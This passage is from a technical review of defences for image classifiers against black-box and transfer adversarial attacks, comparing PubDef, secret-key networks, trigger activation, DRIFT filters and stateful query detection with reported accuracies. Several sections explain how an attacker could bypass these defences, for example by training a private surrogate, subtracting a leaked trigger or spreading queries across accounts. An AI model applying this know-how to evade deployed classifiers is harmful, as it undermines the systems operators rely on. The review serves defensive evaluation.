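Combining robust and ordinary networks can weaken a defence against black-box attacks. One such model in the study ranked second against AutoAttack on the public leaderboard, but did worse than networks with plain adversarial training against seven of the black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks built on ordinary surrogates exploited the model's ordinary component. The same could happen to a randomised ensemble that includes an ordinary network.

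Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images. Djilani and colleagues argue that very large models trained with extensive augmentation no longer have this problem, but their Swin-L has nearly eight times as many weights as a ResNet-50.

### Training on other models' perturbations

Ensemble adversarial training trains a network on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks as well as on itself. It targets transfer directly, but the early results did not last. Three ImageNet networks trained this way mostly resisted MI-FGSM in 2017 but not the newer attack by Liu and colleagues.

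PubDef uses only perturbations from public models. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, presented at ICLR 2024, assume that the attacker can download any public model but can't train one or run a query-based attack. Each attack is then a choice of public model and algorithm, and the defender minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i L(f_\theta(x'_i), y)\right]$$

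where x′ᵢ is the image perturbed by the i-th combination and πᵢ is that combination's weight. In practice, it works well to pick one combination at random for each training step.

Sitawarin and colleagues first considered a randomised defence. They trained four networks, each against PGD perturbations from a different public model, and calculated the best way to choose among them at random. This defence guaranteed 73.0% accuracy on average. A single network trained against perturbations from all four models was between 90.4% and 96.3% accurate, depending on which model the attack came from. In this case, joint training helped far more than keeping the choice of network secret.

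The final version trains on three or four public models, chosen to represent different training methods. The researchers tested it with 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models, or 264 combinations, and reported accuracy under the most successful one:

| Dataset | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | PubDef, clean | PubDef, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
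| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was trained against very few of these combinations. Leaving the model trained to resist image corruption out of the training sources lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 31.7 points. Training against all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy by only about one point.

The 36.2% accuracy for adversarial training on ImageNet seems to conflict with the low attack success rates in *RobustBlack*. One explanation is that half of the 24 public models used as surrogates had robust training. Another is that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was itself a public download. Its accuracy was close to the 35.0% that such a network retains when AutoAttack has full access to it, so one of the surrogates may have been closely related to it. An operator who deploys downloaded weights may be giving the attacker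 an almost perfect surrogate.

Fifty passes through the data also take about half as long with PubDef as with adversarial training, because the developer computes the perturbations once in advance. However, PubDef is vulnerable to attackers outside its assumed limits. PGD with access to the weights reduces its accuracy to zero, and Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a privately trained surrogate could bypass it. An attacker could even train a surrogate with the PubDef recipe and the same public models, so a tester should build that surrogate too.

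### Secret keys and triggers

*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives each network a fixed secret key. Part of the key limits the values passed between layers. Training penalises values outside the limit on ordinary images, and the deployed network raises an alarm when one appears. For example, the limit 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 keeps non-negative values below about 0.28, while 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3 allows them up to about 10.9. The key also sets random scaling factors for the feature channels.

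Using different keys reduced transfer between ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, but the gain over retraining was modest. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.02, the attacked network kept 59.4% accuracy when the two networks had different keys, and 50.2% when they had different starting weights but no keys. The alarm caught only about 1% of the perturbed images at this budget, and 93% at a budget of 0.15 (about 38 grey levels), which is far above the usual budget.

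Sitatapatra adds 0.6% to 7.5% to the computation and gives consistent answers. But each key requires its own training run, and similar keys give poor protection against attacks developed on each other. Shumailov and colleagues consider one key per cheap device impractical, and suggest a few dozen families of devices, with separate keys for customers such as banks. Using separate keys limits the damage when an attacker buys one device and studies it. Adversarial images can also be traced to the key whose network produced them. For FGSM images and sufficiently different keys, a classifier identified the key correctly about 90% of the time.

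Trigger activation adds the same secret pattern τ to every image. In Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, the network learns to classify x + τ correctly but to guess at random on x alone. The direction −τ therefore raises its loss quickly, and an outsider's perturbation is unlikely to point that way. If the loss is linear between x and x + τ, the average loss under attack is at most

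$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_t} \ln C$$

where ε_t is the size of the trigger and C the number of classes. With ten classes, a budget of 8/255 and a trigger of 64/255, the limit is 0.29, equivalent to a probability of 0.75 for the correct class. Real networks are not linear over such distances, and measured robustness stopped improving consistently once the trigger exceeded 16/255.

A version that learns the trigger during training did better. On CIFAR-10, it had 91.9% clean accuracy and averaged 83.9% under seven transfer attacks at 8/255. Adversarial training had 83.3% clean accuracy and averaged 82.3% under the same attacks, but it was more accurate against L2T, one of the stronger attacks (81.1% compared with 77.3%). All the surrogates had ordinary training, so the tests don't cover attackers who train a surrogate with its own trigger or on the hidden model's labels.

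The trigger is also a single point of failure. An attacker who learns it can subtract as much of it as the perturbation budget allows. If the whole trigger fits within the budget, the attacker can remove it from every image with the same perturbation, which reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

### DRIFT and attacks on one filter

DRIFT puts four small filters in front of an unchanged classifier M and draws one for each query. Guesmi and Shafique train the filters to have dissimilar gradients. They give the class scores random weights and compute, for each filter i, the gradient gᵢ of the weighted sum with respect to the image. Training then lowers the squared cosine of the angle between two filters' gradients,

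$$\frac{(g_i \cdot g_j)^2}{\|g_i\|_2^2\,\|g_j\|_2^2}$$

averaged over all pairs of filters and several random weightings. A second term separates the gradients of the filters themselves. The filters have about 3,500 weights in total and add roughly 0.4 milliseconds per image.

Guesmi and Shafique did attack one filter at a time, but they tested the perturbations only on the other three. A deployed system would draw the attacked filter on one query in four. The table takes the most damaging filter to attack for each ImageNet classifier and estimates the system's accuracy if PGD reduces the attacked filter's own accuracy to zero:

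| Classifier | Other three filters | Estimate for all four | Reported under averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 58.6% | 43.9% | 53.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 49.9% | 37.4% | 50.4% |
| DeiT-S | 55.0% | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% |

Under this assumption, attacking a single filter does more damage than the averaged attack in every case. For Inception-v3, this holds unless the attacked filter keeps more than 52% accuracy.

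The averaged attack was also weaker than it could have been. It used five random draws per step, but on ViT-B/16 accuracy fell from 57.6% with five draws to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with 20. Since DRIFT has only four filters, an attacker could calculate the exact average from four gradients, which is less work than five random draws. Every ResNet-v2 result in the one-filter test is also a multiple of 1/189, which suggests a sample of only 189 images and a margin of error of about seven points.

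To simulate attackers unaware of the defence, Guesmi and Shafique computed perturbations on the classifier without its filter. ResNet-v2's accuracy was 53.4% under the VMI-FGSM attack, compared with 84.7% on clean images. They report no results for perturbations computed on a separately trained surrogate, which is what an outsider would have.

### Detecting repeated queries

Query-based attacks can submit tens of thousands of nearly identical images. Stateful detection stores fingerprints of past queries and raises an alarm when too many match. Blacklight, for example, hashes small sections of each image and compares the hashes with those of earlier queries from all users.

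A detector that compares new queries with stored ones can hinder surrogate training when the attacker's images resemble one another. In the Papernot attack, each new image is an altered copy of an earlier one, so the detector may link them. Surrogate training on varied photographs or generated pictures produces no such pattern. The detector can also flag an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same perturbed image, but it can't match a single image made offline, because no stored query is an earlier version of it.

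Similar queries can be harmless, such as successive frames from a surveillance camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* therefore adds a second check, which looks for a pattern in the scores over time. Query-based attacks produce such a pattern because each image depends on earlier answers. The method detected all the attacks in its tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

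The second check may miss an attacker who keeps resubmitting one finished image to a randomised network, because that attacker doesn't adapt to the network's answers. A separate rule for repeated images would be safer. Attackers can also spread queries over many accounts, which defeats detectors that examine each account separately.

### Whether the gains add up

A test of whether randomisation and adversarial training add to each other needs four cases: neither defence, each one alone, and both. Most tests leave out at least one. Ma and colleagues combined LeapNet with adversarial training on Belgian traffic signs and gained up to 40.6 points over an adversarially trained ResNet-34 under the Square attack, which random answers disrupt. They did not report results for LeapNet alone on that dataset.

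Sitawarin and colleagues tested all four cases with random input noise, using 1,000 Square queries per image on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean, no noise | Attacked, no noise | Clean, with noise | Attacked, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

Noise and adversarial training each add about 66 points when used alone, but adding either one to the other gains only about 12 more. Combining them is still worthwhile against this attack. The result is weak evidence about transfer attacks, because the attacker submits a finished image and there is no search for the noise to disrupt.

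The evidence is mixed on whether combining adversarial training with ensemble diversity helps against transfer attacks. In the same study, adversarially trained DVERGE and TRS ensembles kept 59.6% and 66.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best single network kept 68.8%. On CIFAR-100, the TRS ensemble kept 39.1%, compared with 32.8% for the single network.

DRIFT's results show that adding an adversarial loss to random filters is not enough. Without the separation terms, ResNet-v2 kept only 3.7% accuracy against averaged-gradient attacks, compared with 53.8% for the full method. The adversarial loss used perturbations computed on the unfiltered classifier, so this was not a test of full adversarial training.

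### Matching the defence to the attacker

Operators should treat published gains cautiously. *RobustBlack* leaves randomised defences for future work. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) found that most new defences helped little against attackers who adapted to them. On each of two datasets, seven of the nine defences it tested improved accuracy by less than 25%.

If the attacker has one attempt and a public surrogate, PubDef has the most direct evidence, provided the weights stay secret. Adversarial training is the safer choice if the attacker might train a surrogate. Switching has no demonstrated advantage here. The first test should be a transfer attack from a wide range of public models, including robust ones and any model the operator fine-tuned. It should use a recent image-transformation attack and measure success on a single random draw.

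If attackers can make many attempts, the operator should instead combine a fixed, adversarially trained network with a query limit and stateful detection. Evidence supports using input noise against the Square attack, but the noise also gives the same adversarial image a new chance to succeed each time it is submitted. To test the defences, the operator should first submit each perturbed image as often as the limit allows and count the images that succeed at least once, using unaltered images as a control. The operator should then run a query-based attack that uses the full query allowance.

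An attacker who knows the design but not the weights or keys can build a similar system. Adversarial training again has the strongest evidence, and is the only one of these fixed defences with substantial evidence of protection if the weights leak. Secret keys worked well for Gmail's file classifier, but the image results for Sitatapatra are much weaker. In the first test, an independent team receives the code and training data, trains its own copy with new seeds and keys, and uses that copy to attack the hidden system. For a randomised network, the operator should also commission a white-box test that attacks individual paths, averages their gradients and runs ARC. If the randomised network can't beat a fixed, adversarially trained one with similar clean accuracy, the operator should deploy the fixed one.
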